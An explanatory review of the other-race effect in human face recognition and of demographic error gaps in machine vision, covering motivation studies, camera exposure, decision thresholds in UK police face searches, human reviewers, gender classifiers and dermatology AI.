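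Trzewik and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the earlier studies. Participants saw the same photograph in both phases, so they may have remembered the picture and not the person. The usual measures of memory can also mistake a change in willingness to answer "yes" for a change in memory. The formula for d′ assumes that familiarity varies equally among old and new faces. Suppose instead that new faces have an average familiarity of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and old faces have an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1.25. An observer who answers "yes" whenever familiarity exceeds c then has:

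d′ = (1 − c) / 1.25 + c = 0.8 + 0.2c

A stricter observer gets a higher d′ without remembering anything better. People tend to be stricter with own-race faces, so this could inflate the other-race effect, but probably not by much. In Lemler and colleagues' experiment, the White observers' false alarms imply a criterion (c) of 0.95 for White faces and 0.50 for Black faces. That difference would add 0.09 to d′ for White faces, out of a total own-race advantage of 0.46.

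In three experiments, Trzewik and colleagues tested memory with both the original and new views of each face, and used measures that control for this problem. Participants still recognised members of their own group better than outsiders, and members of high-status groups better than those of low-status groups. The labelling effect therefore seems to reflect a real difference in memory for people.

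How much motivation contributes to the other-race effect is less clear. Participants in these experiments had lifelong practice with the kinds of faces they saw, so the effect of the labels shows that a lack of interest can impair recognition where skill is high. In a doctoral thesis at Durham University, Tüttenberg found that motivation could change memory only for kinds of faces with which participants had expertise. Some more direct evidence across races comes from research described by Ng and colleagues (2015), in which drawing attention to a shared university removed the effect in European American observers of Black and White faces.

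### Instructions to look for the individual

In 2007, Hugenberg, Miller and Claypool tried instead to raise motivation. They told participants about the other-race effect and asked them to look for what distinguishes people of the same race from one another, especially in other-race faces. Participants recognized those faces better, and the effect shrank or disappeared. Correll and colleagues observe that participants also learned about a weakness and received a strategy for overcoming it, so motivation might not have caused the improvement.

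Later attempts mostly failed to find any improvement. According to *Pre-registered Research Grant Report by Tomás A. Palma* (2023), only two of ten replications succeeded. If each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, there would be two or fewer successes less than once in 10,000 times. If each had a 30% chance, which is possible for small studies, there would be that few more than a third of the time. The count alone is therefore compatible with either a small effect or none.

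Palma and colleagues then ran two larger experiments, published as *Do individuation instructions reduce the cross-race effect?* (2023). After exclusions they had 310 White participants in the United States and 293 in Portugal. Each person studied 20 Black and 20 White faces, then judged whether they had seen each of 80 faces, half of them new. The usual other-race effect appeared, but the individuation instruction did not reduce it in either country. The instruction also did not help people with more cross-race contact, although the categorization-individuation model predicts that it should.

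With about 300 people in each condition, the combined data gave roughly an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 0.23 standard deviations. The average own-race advantage in Meissner and Brigham's data was 0.82. These units are comparable if people's scores on the two groups of faces correlate at about 0.5. In that case, an instruction that removed much more than a quarter of an effect that size would probably have been detected.

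Wan, Crookes and colleagues (2015), in *A cultural setting where the other-race effect on face recognition has no ...*, had already found a similar result in five studies with 480 Asian and Caucasian participants. The instruction did not help at any level of experience, even when the test used new photographs, and contact with the other group predicted the size of the other-race effect. Wan and colleagues suggested that lack of motivation matters mainly when people from a high-status group look at faces from a lower-status one, as when White Americans look at Black faces. The later American experiment tested that combination, and the instruction still did not help.

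*Real-life outgroup exposure, self-reported outgroup contact and the other-race effect* (Stelter, Simon and colleagues, 2023) found that White participants in one study remembered White faces better than Black ones by 1.26 standard deviations, and that Black participants did too, by 1.03. Both groups may have paid more attention to White faces because of their higher status. But Black Americans also see many White faces, and these particular White faces may have been easier to remember. The difference disappeared when the researchers tested another sample of Black Americans with computer-generated faces, so the choice of faces is probably part of the explanation.

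An instruction might also fail because people ignore it. Guilbert, Kinoshita and Curby (2024), in *Individuating and categorizing faces*, addressed this by giving participants a task that required attending to either identity or race while they learned the faces. Attending to identity did not reduce the other-race effect. Attending to race eliminated it when the list of faces was short, but only by making people worse at recognizing own-race faces. This roughly matches the numerical example, where withdrawing attention hurts a skilled observer more than adding attention helps an unskilled one.

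### Whether people try less hard

If lack of motivation causes the effect, people should put less effort into other-race faces. Crookes and Rhodes tested this in *Poor recognition of other-race faces cannot always be explained by a lack ...* (2017) by giving Caucasian participants Australian and Chinese versions of the Cambridge Face Memory Test. The participants reported putting more effort into telling the other-race faces apart, as Wan and colleagues' participants had. In *Face-blind for other-race faces*, a study of 550 people, 8.1% of the Caucasians and Asians raised where their own group was the majority recognised other-race faces poorly enough to meet the clinical criterion for face blindness. Lack of contact and low general ability with faces made this more likely, but putting less effort into other-race faces did not.

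Reports of effort need some caution, since people may say they tried harder simply because the task was harder. In a University of York thesis, *Perceptual and Neural Mechanisms of the Other-Race Effect in Face Recognition*, Wang (2022) measured time instead and found no sign that participants spent longer on own-race faces. Wang also found that people who did well with own-race faces tended to do well with other-race ones, and that participants of different races found similar items difficult. Wang takes this as evidence that people process both kinds of face in fundamentally similar ways.

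The correlation is weaker evidence against a motivational cause than the timing is. If a lack of interest lowered everyone's other-race score by the same amount, the correlation between own-race and other-race scores would not change. It would fall only if the loss varied a lot from person to person.

Participants in all these experiments know that the researchers want them to tell faces apart, so they may try equally hard with every face. A shopkeeper has no such reason to study every customer's face and may pay more attention to some than to others. That difference could affect a later identification even if it adds little to the other-race effect in a laboratory.

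### Prejudice and recognition

Disliking another group might make people less interested in its members, but the evidence linking dislike directly to face recognition is weak. Correll and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Ferguson and colleagues, who found no clear association in earlier studies and none in their own data, whether they measured attitudes explicitly or implicitly.

A more recent thesis from the University of Cape Town, *A Meta-analytic Review of the Contact, Outgroup Ethnic-Nationality Effect (OENE) and Prejudice* (Mac Donnell, 2023), combined 54 studies with 8,418 participants. It did find that higher prejudice went with less contact and with poorer identification of people from other groups. However, some of the prejudice data came from people similar to the participants rather than the participants themselves, because Mac Donnell matched samples to results from Project Implicit,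 a Harvard project that collects tests of people's attitudes. Places with more prejudice may also be more segregated.

Prejudice could therefore be related to recognition only because it reduces contact. The resulting correlation would probably be very small. Singh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.15 between contact and the other-race effect. If prejudice and contact correlated at −0.3, the correlation between prejudice and the other-race effect would be the product of the two, 0.045.

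One study found a link in the opposite direction. Trawiński, Aslanian and Cheung (2021), in *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces*, tested 53 White students in Abu Dhabi who had fairly extensive experience with Asian people. They measured implicit bias by comparing how quickly the students sorted faces and words when Asian faces shared a response key with positive words versus negative words. Students with a more positive bias towards Asians recognised Asian faces less well, mainly if they were good at recognising faces in general. Walker and Hewstone had earlier found that people with a more positive bias discriminated other-race faces better. With only 53 participants, a result that depends on how bias and ability combine could easily fail to replicate.

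### How much these factors explain

People's motivation when they look at a face probably explains a small part of the other-race effect in laboratory memory tests, and perhaps none of it in some settings. Labels can impair recognition of the kinds of faces people are skilled at recognizing, but in the largest experiments, encouraging people to individuate other-race faces did not make up for a lack of skill. *The combined influence of the own-age, -gender, and -ethnicity biases on face recognition* reaches a compatible conclusion, attributing people's advantage with their own age group and gender to motivation but their advantage with their own ethnic group to individuation.

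Evidence against motivation does not necessarily support experience as the cause. Across six studies with 2,660 participants, Stelter and colleagues found no relation between the other-race effect and the mix of people where participants lived or travelled, and almost none with the contact they reported. Motivation and experience are also hard to separate over a lifetime. A child who does not want to make friends in another group gets less practice with its faces, and researchers who test only adults would attribute the result entirely to experience.

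### The nearest counterparts in networks

The group labels in the labelling experiment would not change the embedding that an ordinary face recognition network produces, because the network receives only a crop of the face. A network belongs to no group and has no motive to favor anyone, yet networks trained mainly on one group still show error gaps. Social motives are therefore not necessary for such a gap. They may still contribute to the gap in people, because the effect can have more causes in people than in networks.

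The people who build a network have motives, and they decide which errors to measure and fix. Suppose 90% of the pairs in a company's main test come from group A and the rest from group B. Reducing A's error rate by one percentage point improves the overall score by 0.9 points, while the same reduction for B improves it by 0.1. A team trying to raise that score has nine times as much reason to work on A, even if nobody on it prefers either group. If customers asked for a separate error rate for each group, the team's priorities would change, much as the role of spy changed whose faces people remembered.

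An observer's interest takes effect while they are looking and can change from one face to the next, whereas a developer's choices of training photographs, objective and threshold take effect earlier and influence how the system processes every face. The developers' race matters only if it influences one of those choices. Developers with good intentions still have to retrain the network or improve the photographs. In one respect they have an easier problem than psychologists, because they can count the pairs in a test set, while nobody can directly observe how much a witness cared about a face.

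Wang and Deng gave each group its own margin, which required the network to achieve more separation for some groups than for others. This looks a little like motivation, but the researchers chose the goal, and the margins apply only during training.

Models that accept both text and images can be tested more like the participants in the human experiments, because a user can give them a group label or an instruction to look for individual features. Researchers could show such a model the same pair of faces with different labels and check whether its answers changed. If they did, the most likely reason would be an association between words and images learned in training, and more varied training examples would be a better remedy than a prompt telling the model to try harder.

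## Image quality, decision thresholds and human review

The causes discussed so far lie in the observer, whether a person or a network. But a face recognition system also depends on a camera, a decision threshold that someone has to choose and, in police work, the people who check its results. Any of these can widen an error gap, even if the network learned from balanced data.

### How cameras record darker skin

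Cameras usually set their exposure for the whole scene. Darker skin reflects less light, so a dark-skinned face in front of a bright wall can come out underexposed, with little contrast between its features. More varied training photographs may improve a network's performance on such images, but training cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded.

In 2019, Cook and colleagues tested eleven commercial systems on 363 people, most of them Black or White. Cavazos and colleagues report that skin reflectance, the share of light that skin reflects, had the greatest effect on performance. For people with darker skin, the systems took longer to take a photograph and gave lower similarity scores to two images of the same person.

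*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) explains that Cook and colleagues ran one commercial matcher on images from eleven different camera kiosks, although some summaries give the impression that they compared eleven algorithms. The effect of skin reflectance varied between kiosks and almost disappeared with the most accurate one. Because the matcher and its training data stayed the same throughout, a gap that changed with the camera cannot come from training data alone.

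The earlier two-feature example suggests that poor image capture should cause more missed matches and fewer false matches. If a learner keeps both features but bad lighting raises the measurement error for group B from 1 to 1.5, missed matches for B rise from 15.7% to 44%, while false matches fall from 32.1% to about 26%. Random noise makes two photographs of one person look less alike, unlike crowding, which makes different people look more alike. This difference disappears if the lighting hides the same feature in every photograph, because the learner then does no better than if it had discarded that feature.

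In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether dark skin also causes false matches. They used only photographs of African American men, since comparisons between Black and White people mix skin tone with differences in face shape and hairstyle. Three observers rated the skin tone in each image on a six-point scale. The researchers then took pairs of images showing different men and compared those with the highest similarity scores, the top one in 10,000, with those from the middle of the range. If dark skin caused false matches, darker images should have been more common among the highest-scoring pairs. The results suggested that skin tone was not the main cause.

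These findings are compatible. Cook and colleagues measured similarity between images of the same person and showed that dark skin can lead to missed matches with some cameras. False matches between different people may have other causes, such as the crowding described earlier.

Krishnapriya and colleagues compared four algorithms on African American and Caucasian faces. Two were more accurate on African American faces and the other two on Caucasian faces. When the researchers kept only photographs that met the international standard for passport pictures, accuracy improved for both groups with all four algorithms. Cavazos and colleagues report that differences in image quality explained only part of the gap.

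Poor photographs make faces harder to recognize for both human observers and networks, so better lighting and cameras that set their exposure for the face should help both. If image capture were the only cause of a gap in accuracy, Black and White observers would both do worse on the same faces, and so would networks trained on either group. There would be no crossover, in which each does better on the group it has seen more often.

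### Why gaps grow on difficult photographs

Cavazos and colleagues kept photographic conditions nearly constant in their own experiment. Their photographs of East Asian and Caucasian people all came from one university in a single academic year and were taken indoors with the same model of camera. The image pairs had three levels of difficulty, called Good, Bad and Ugly.

On the Good pairs, all four algorithms were nearly perfect for both groups, though the two older ones did slightly better on Caucasian faces at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. On the Bad pairs, the older two had a clear gap between the groups and the newer two had almost none. On the Ugly pairs, every algorithm except the oldest did better on Caucasian faces.

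The exception may come from how the pairs were chosen. The collection's creators sorted pairs by the scores of the three best algorithms in a 2006 competition, and the oldest algorithm in this experiment combines three top performers from that competition. The Ugly pairs were therefore already hard for that algorithm, whichever group they came from.

The gap between groups can be larger on difficult pairs even if poor photographs harm both groups equally. Suppose scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 3.72 standard deviations above their average, which gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens if same-person scores are always half a standard deviation lower for group B than for group A.

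| Photographs | Average same-person score, A | Average same-person score, B | Pairs accepted, A | Pairs accepted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7.0 | 6.5 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Poor | 4.0 | 3.5 | 61% | 41% |

Poor photographs lower both groups' scores by the same amount, yet the gap grows from 0.2 to 20 percentage points. With good photographs, nearly every same-person pair is far above the threshold, so a small disadvantage has little effect. AUC would be above 0.99 for both groups even with the poor photographs. A vendor who tests on clear portraits could truthfully report almost no gap for a system with a large gap on security footage.

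### One threshold for everyone

Cavazos and colleagues found that all four of the algorithms they tested needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for Caucasian faces to reach the same false match rate. With a single threshold, the algorithms would therefore mistake East Asian people for one another more often than Caucasian people. O'Toole and colleagues (2012) had found the same pattern for Asian and Caucasian faces in two sets of photographs, even though accuracy was slightly better for Asian faces in the easier set. Krishnapriya and colleagues found that all four of their algorithms needed a higher threshold for African American faces, including the two that were more accurate on those faces.

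People err in the same direction. In Meissner and Brigham's review, observers required less evidence before saying they recognised an other-race face. To equalise false matches, they would have to be stricter with other-race faces. In the memory experiment described at the start of this discussion, White observers wrongly recognised 31% of new Black faces and 17% of new White ones. If they had been strict enough to lower the false recognition rate for Black faces to 17%, they would have correctly recognised only 37% of the Black faces they had seen before, down from 55%.

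The trade-off is similar in the two-feature example, where a stricter limit for group B only replaced false matches with missed ones. No other limit does much better, because B's two error rates always add up to at least 83%, while A's add up to 50%.

Separate thresholds work well when one group's scores are uniformly higher. If same-person and different-person pairs in group B all score 0.1 higher than in group A, raising B's threshold by 0.1 gives both groups identical error rates. Engineers can check whether a uniform shift explains the whole difference by setting each group's threshold to produce the same false match rate, then comparing the share of same-person pairs the system accepts in each group. Any remaining gap in acceptance reflects a loss of discriminability.

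### The algorithm behind UK police searches

British police use one such system to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs that officers took of people in custody. Police submit a still from a security camera or a phone, called a probe image, and the software returns a list of similar faces. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports about 25,000 searches a month in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system.

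The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the tests. The laboratory recruited 401 people, mostly through agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The photographs were divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background. With no threshold, Cognitec's algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

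The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the collection, so any result was a mistake. For each threshold, the table gives the share of searches for people in the collection that returned the right person, and the share of searches for people not in the collection that returned at least one wrong person.

| Person in probe image | Right person, 0.90 | Right person, 0.80 | Wrong person, 0.80 | Wrong person, 0.75 | Wrong person, 0.70 |
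|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, there were no wrong results for anyone. At 0.80, the rate of wrong results was about 100 times as high for Black women as for White women. The ratio drops to 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, but the difference grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because the combined rate for White people was 0.04%, which probably represents a single search.

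At a threshold of 0.80, the system returned the right person in 98.7% of searches for White people. Bringing wrong results for Asian and Black people down to the White rate would require separate thresholds for each group, both between 0.85 and 0.90. In that range, the system still returned the right person in 98% to 99% of searches for Asian people, so their gap came almost entirely from higher scores. For Black people, it returned the right person in only 87% to 97% of searches, so lower discriminability probably contributed too.

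Even a separate threshold for each race would work poorly. Black women had far more wrong results than Black men. At 0.90, the system missed Black men more often than Black women, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A threshold strict enough to protect Black women would cause unnecessary misses among Black men. The operator would also have to know or guess the group of an unidentified person in a blurred image.

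The probe images in these tests were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and much police footage is worse. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, which matters because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If each comparison has a probability f of a false match and the comparisons are independent, then for N photographs:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

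If f is one in a million, the chance is 16% for 180,000 photographs and nearly 100% for 19 million. The rates in the table therefore do not apply directly to police searches, even at the same threshold.

Who police search for also affects who appears in the results. The laboratory calculated that if probe images matched the demographic mix of people arrested, then at a threshold of 0.70, White men would make up 29% of the wrong people at the top of the list and Black women 9%. It concluded that the choice of probe images can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. But White men made up 69% of the people arrested and Black women 1%, so the algorithm still had a large effect.

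### What the Home Office and police did

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation of internal documents, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

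That fall does not show how many useful leads police lost. The threshold could have removed only mistakes, if the 14% were all the searches in which the right person was in the database, or only correct matches, or a mix of the two. To judge the trade-off, the police would have to count how many of the lost results had led to the right person.

The Home Office and the Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. According to the official *Summary*, over 99% of searches return the right person at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the share was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the official figure comes from the same test, police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were already large. The *Summary* describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances",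 which seems too reassuring.

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The Home Office had also bought a new algorithm from Idemia, which it planned to test in operation in early 2026.

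The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports much better results on the same photographs. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong match was 3,051, so any threshold between them produced no errors. Differences between groups appeared at thresholds outside that range. At a threshold strict enough to reject 5% of correct matches, the system returned the right person in 97.4% of searches for Asian people, 95.2% for White people and 92.5% for Black people.

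When the new algorithm did make false matches, they were spread more evenly between Black and White people. At an overall false match rate of 2%, its rate was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for White people. Cognitec's algorithm, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 5.5% and 0.04%. A perfect result on 401 people doesn't rule out errors, especially in smaller groups. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and even if none of 60 people produces a false match, the rate among similar people could be as high as 5%. Poorer photographs could also make the two ranges of scores overlap.

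Live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, raises the same question about thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* describes an earlier laboratory test of such a system. The system produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.64 or above. Between 0.58 and 0.64 it produced eight, too few to reveal anything but an extreme difference between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56, it produced significantly more false matches for Black people. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

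The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm used for searching old images was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some users had searched with photographs that were blurred or contained several faces. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, gives the inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026. Police made 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The much lower rate of 14% under the stricter setting of 2024 suggests that police had not gone back to that setting.

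A week earlier, the government had announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police, and a new independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The Home Office relies on people to stop the algorithm's mistakes from causing harm. A trained operator compares each possible match with the probe image, and an investigating officer then checks it again and looks for other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results do not show how well these checks work.

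Reviewers have a hard task because the software has already picked out the closest lookalikes from millions of faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specialist examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher.

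An other-race effect in reviewers could increase the ratio between the algorithm's error rates for Black and White people. In the laboratory's tests at a threshold of 0.75, 23.7% of searches for Black people who were not in the database returned a wrong person, compared with 2.4% for White people, a ratio of about 10. If White reviewers accepted 31% of the wrong Black candidates and 17% of the wrong White ones, as in the memory experiment, about 73 of every 1,000 such searches for Black people would end in a mistake, compared with 4 of every 1,000 for White people. The review would remove most of the mistakes but raise the ratio to about 18.

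This calculation may overstate reviewers' errors because it borrows error rates from a memory test, while reviewers can look at both photographs for as long as they like. But it also assumes that reviewers are no more likely to err on pairs that fooled the algorithm. Jeckeln and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is wrong, since students in their matching test made mistakes on many of the same pairs as an ArcFace network. If reviewers tend to err on the same pairs as the algorithm, they will catch fewer of its errors.

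Knowing the algorithm's answer can also sway a reviewer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces looked. Some pairs carried a label saying that a computer or another person had judged them the same or different. The labels did not change how well volunteers told same-person from different-person pairs, but they shifted the response criterion. A "same" label made volunteers more inclined to see a match, whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. A place on a police candidate list is something like a "same" label, and it may add to the leniency observers already show with other-race faces.

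The inspectors found signs of such deference. Some investigators did not know that a search result was only a lead, not evidence, and some acted without enough further checks. In a few cases, according to Bot Mutiny, officers relied so heavily on the results that they acted inappropriately. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But police do not always log their use of the system, so some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

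Combining reviewers from different groups might help. If two people make independent errors and a police force averages their judgments, the discriminability of the pair is:

combined d′ = (d′₁ + d′₂) / √2

The table applies this to the scores from the memory experiment with Black and White observers.

| Reviewers | d′ for Black faces | d′ for White faces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two White | 0.88 | 1.53 | 0.65 in favour of White faces |
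| One Black, one White | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 in favour of White faces |
| Two Black | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.15 in favour of Black faces |

The mixed pair has a much smaller gap than two White reviewers, partly because it does worse on White faces. A force could instead assign reviewers according to the faces in each case. That alone would hardly reduce false matches in this example, because Black observers had more hits on Black faces than White observers did, but wrongly recognised almost as many new ones (30%). If they had been strict enough to lower their hit rate to the White observers' 55%, their false-alarm rate would have fallen to 25%.

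Two reviewers looking at the same poor photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, whatever their race, so the real benefit may be smaller. An experiment could measure it by giving Black and White reviewers the same wrong candidates from a working police system and showing half the reviewers the algorithm's scores.

The order of the checks may matter as much as who makes them. In a 2018 face-matching study, Phillips, Yates and colleagues found that combining one forensic examiner's judgment with the best algorithm's score was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgments. To get this benefit, a reviewer has to form an independent opinion first. Police could hide the scores and the candidates' ranking until the reviewer has recorded a decision. They could also include some lists that contain only people known to be innocent, to measure how often each reviewer accepts a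 false match.

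## Error gaps in other vision tasks

A face recognition system has to tell one person from another. Many other vision systems only have to classify or detect, for example by labeling a mole as cancerous or benign, finding a pedestrian in a street scene or naming an object in a photograph. These systems also make more errors on some groups than on others, even though they never have to tell two members of the same group apart.

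Error gaps in other vision tasks may share three causes with gaps in face recognition: too few training examples, features that suit one group better than another, and poor image capture. Labels may also fit one group's images better than another's, because what counts as a stove or a bed can depend on where people live. This cause has no counterpart in the human other-race effect, since whether two photographs show the same person does not depend on where that person lives.

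### Gender classification

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Skin tone was probably not the cause. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) digitally altered the skin tone in photographs and concluded that it did not drive the gap. Hair length did not explain it either, since the gap did not depend on whether the hair was visible. Lip and eye makeup, however, were strong cues for a female face. A network that relies on makeup will do worse on any group of women who wear less of it, much like the earlier two-feature learner that kept the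 wrong feature.

*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* reports that by 2021 Amazon's and Microsoft's programs had become much more accurate on the darker-skinned women in the same test. But on a second image collection, both programs and an open-source classifier were least accurate for African American women.

Two studies from October 2025 tried to close the gap with balanced data. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined existing collections into BalancedFace, a dataset balanced by age, race and gender. They trained the same network design on BalancedFace and on two older collections, UTKFace and FairFace. Training on BalancedFace instead of FairFace more than halved the largest racial difference in the share of women classified correctly.

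The table uses two measures from the human memory experiments, d′ and the criterion C, to show what changed. Both are calculated from the published rates, with "female" counted as a "yes", so a woman labelled female is a hit and a man labelled female is a false alarm.

| Training set | Black women correct | Black men correct | C, Black faces | d′, Black faces | d′, White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
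| UTKFace | 55.0% | 92.5% | 0.66 | 1.57 | 1.80 |
| FairFace | 65.0% | 75.8% | 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| BalancedFace | 72.1% | 73.5% | 0.02 | 1.21 | 1.50 |

The UTKFace network had a strict criterion for labelling a Black face female, so it misclassified many Black women and few Black men. Balanced training removed nearly all of that strictness, but it did not narrow the gap in discriminability. The difference in d′ between White and Black faces was 0.23 with UTKFace, 0.28 with BalancedFace and 0.39 with FairFace. Bahiru and colleagues appear to have tested each network on photographs from its own collection, so some of the differences between networks may come from the test images.

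In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) started with a network that correctly classified 97.9% of men but only 48.6% of women in a set of mostly East Asian faces. They had the network label new photographs, then retrained it on equal numbers of faces it had labelled male and female. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it with true labels.

| Version | Men correct | Women correct | Accuracy | d′ |
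|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% | 2.01 |
| Own labels, equal numbers | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 1.68 |
| True labels, FairFace | 95.4% | 79.7% | 87.5% | 2.51 |
| True labels, FairFace and then a mixed set | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 3.55 |

Retraining on the network's own labels cut the gap between men and women from 49 points to 5, but d′ fell, so the method had mainly moved the threshold. If scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, moving the original network's threshold to a neutral point would have given about 84% accuracy for both without retraining. Retraining on true labels did more because it made the network better at telling men and women apart, especially when the mixed set included photographs from the same collection as the test.

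When the new photographs showed only East Asian women, the method was less accurate than ordinary self-labelling (71.6% versus 81.3%). Every face that the network labels male in such a set is a mistake, and because the method takes equal numbers of faces labelled male and female, these mistakes make up half of the training data.

Balanced training data does not guarantee equal accuracy. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center study in which every model was trained on equal numbers of women and men, yet each was at least somewhat more accurate for one gender than the other.

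### Skin disease on dark skin

Most public collections of skin images show light skin. To test the effect, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled 656 photographs from Stanford clinics, each with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis. They grouped patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They matched the 207 images of types V and VI to 208 images of types I and II by diagnosis, age, sex and date where they could.

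The table gives the AUC of three algorithms for distinguishing malignant lesions from benign ones. The researchers could fine-tune only two of them because the third, ModelDerm, was available only online.

| Algorithm | Its original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, fine-tuned | Dark skin, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
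| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three skin cancer classifiers did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than chance. At the threshold chosen on its original test data, DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin. Fine-tuning two of the classifiers on a few hundred new images closed the gap in both, whereas training methods designed to make DeepDerm more robust across groups did not reduce it. The new images came from the same clinics as the test images, though, so the gap might reopen at another hospital.

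How the photographs were taken explains less of this gap than one might expect. Three dermatologists rated the photographs and found no significant difference in quality between light and dark skin. But signs such as redness are harder to see on dark skin, even in a sharp, well-lit photograph.

Labeling errors may contribute too, because many training sets rely on dermatologists who diagnose from photographs alone. When the same three dermatologists diagnosed common diseases this way, their majority vote caught 93% of cancers on light skin but 62% on dark skin. A network trained on such labels would learn to classify some cancers on dark skin as benign, and adding more labels of the same kind would not correct this.

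For all three algorithms, AUC fell more from the original test to the light-skinned patients at Stanford than from light-skinned to dark-skinned patients. Something other than skin tone therefore caused much of the drop, and later studies suggest it was the mix of diseases. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on 2,500 cases and found that its errors were associated with the type of skin condition and not with demographic factors. But only 63 of the patients with a recorded skin type had dark skin, so the study could have missed a ten-point difference between the model's accuracy on them and its overall accuracy.

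Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, directly compared disease type and skin tone as causes of error. Their network, trained on skin cancers, had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across diagnostic categories) of 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of conditions such as eczema and infections. The gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.14, and for three other models it ranged from 0.10 to 0.18.

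The comparison shows that unfamiliar diseases matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence about skin tone. The difference between the best and worst groups cannot be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With roughly 65 test images per group, about a quarter of them malignant, chance would produce a difference of around 0.11 even if a model were equally accurate on every group. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), gives a steadier estimate because it pools studies, and it found AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin.

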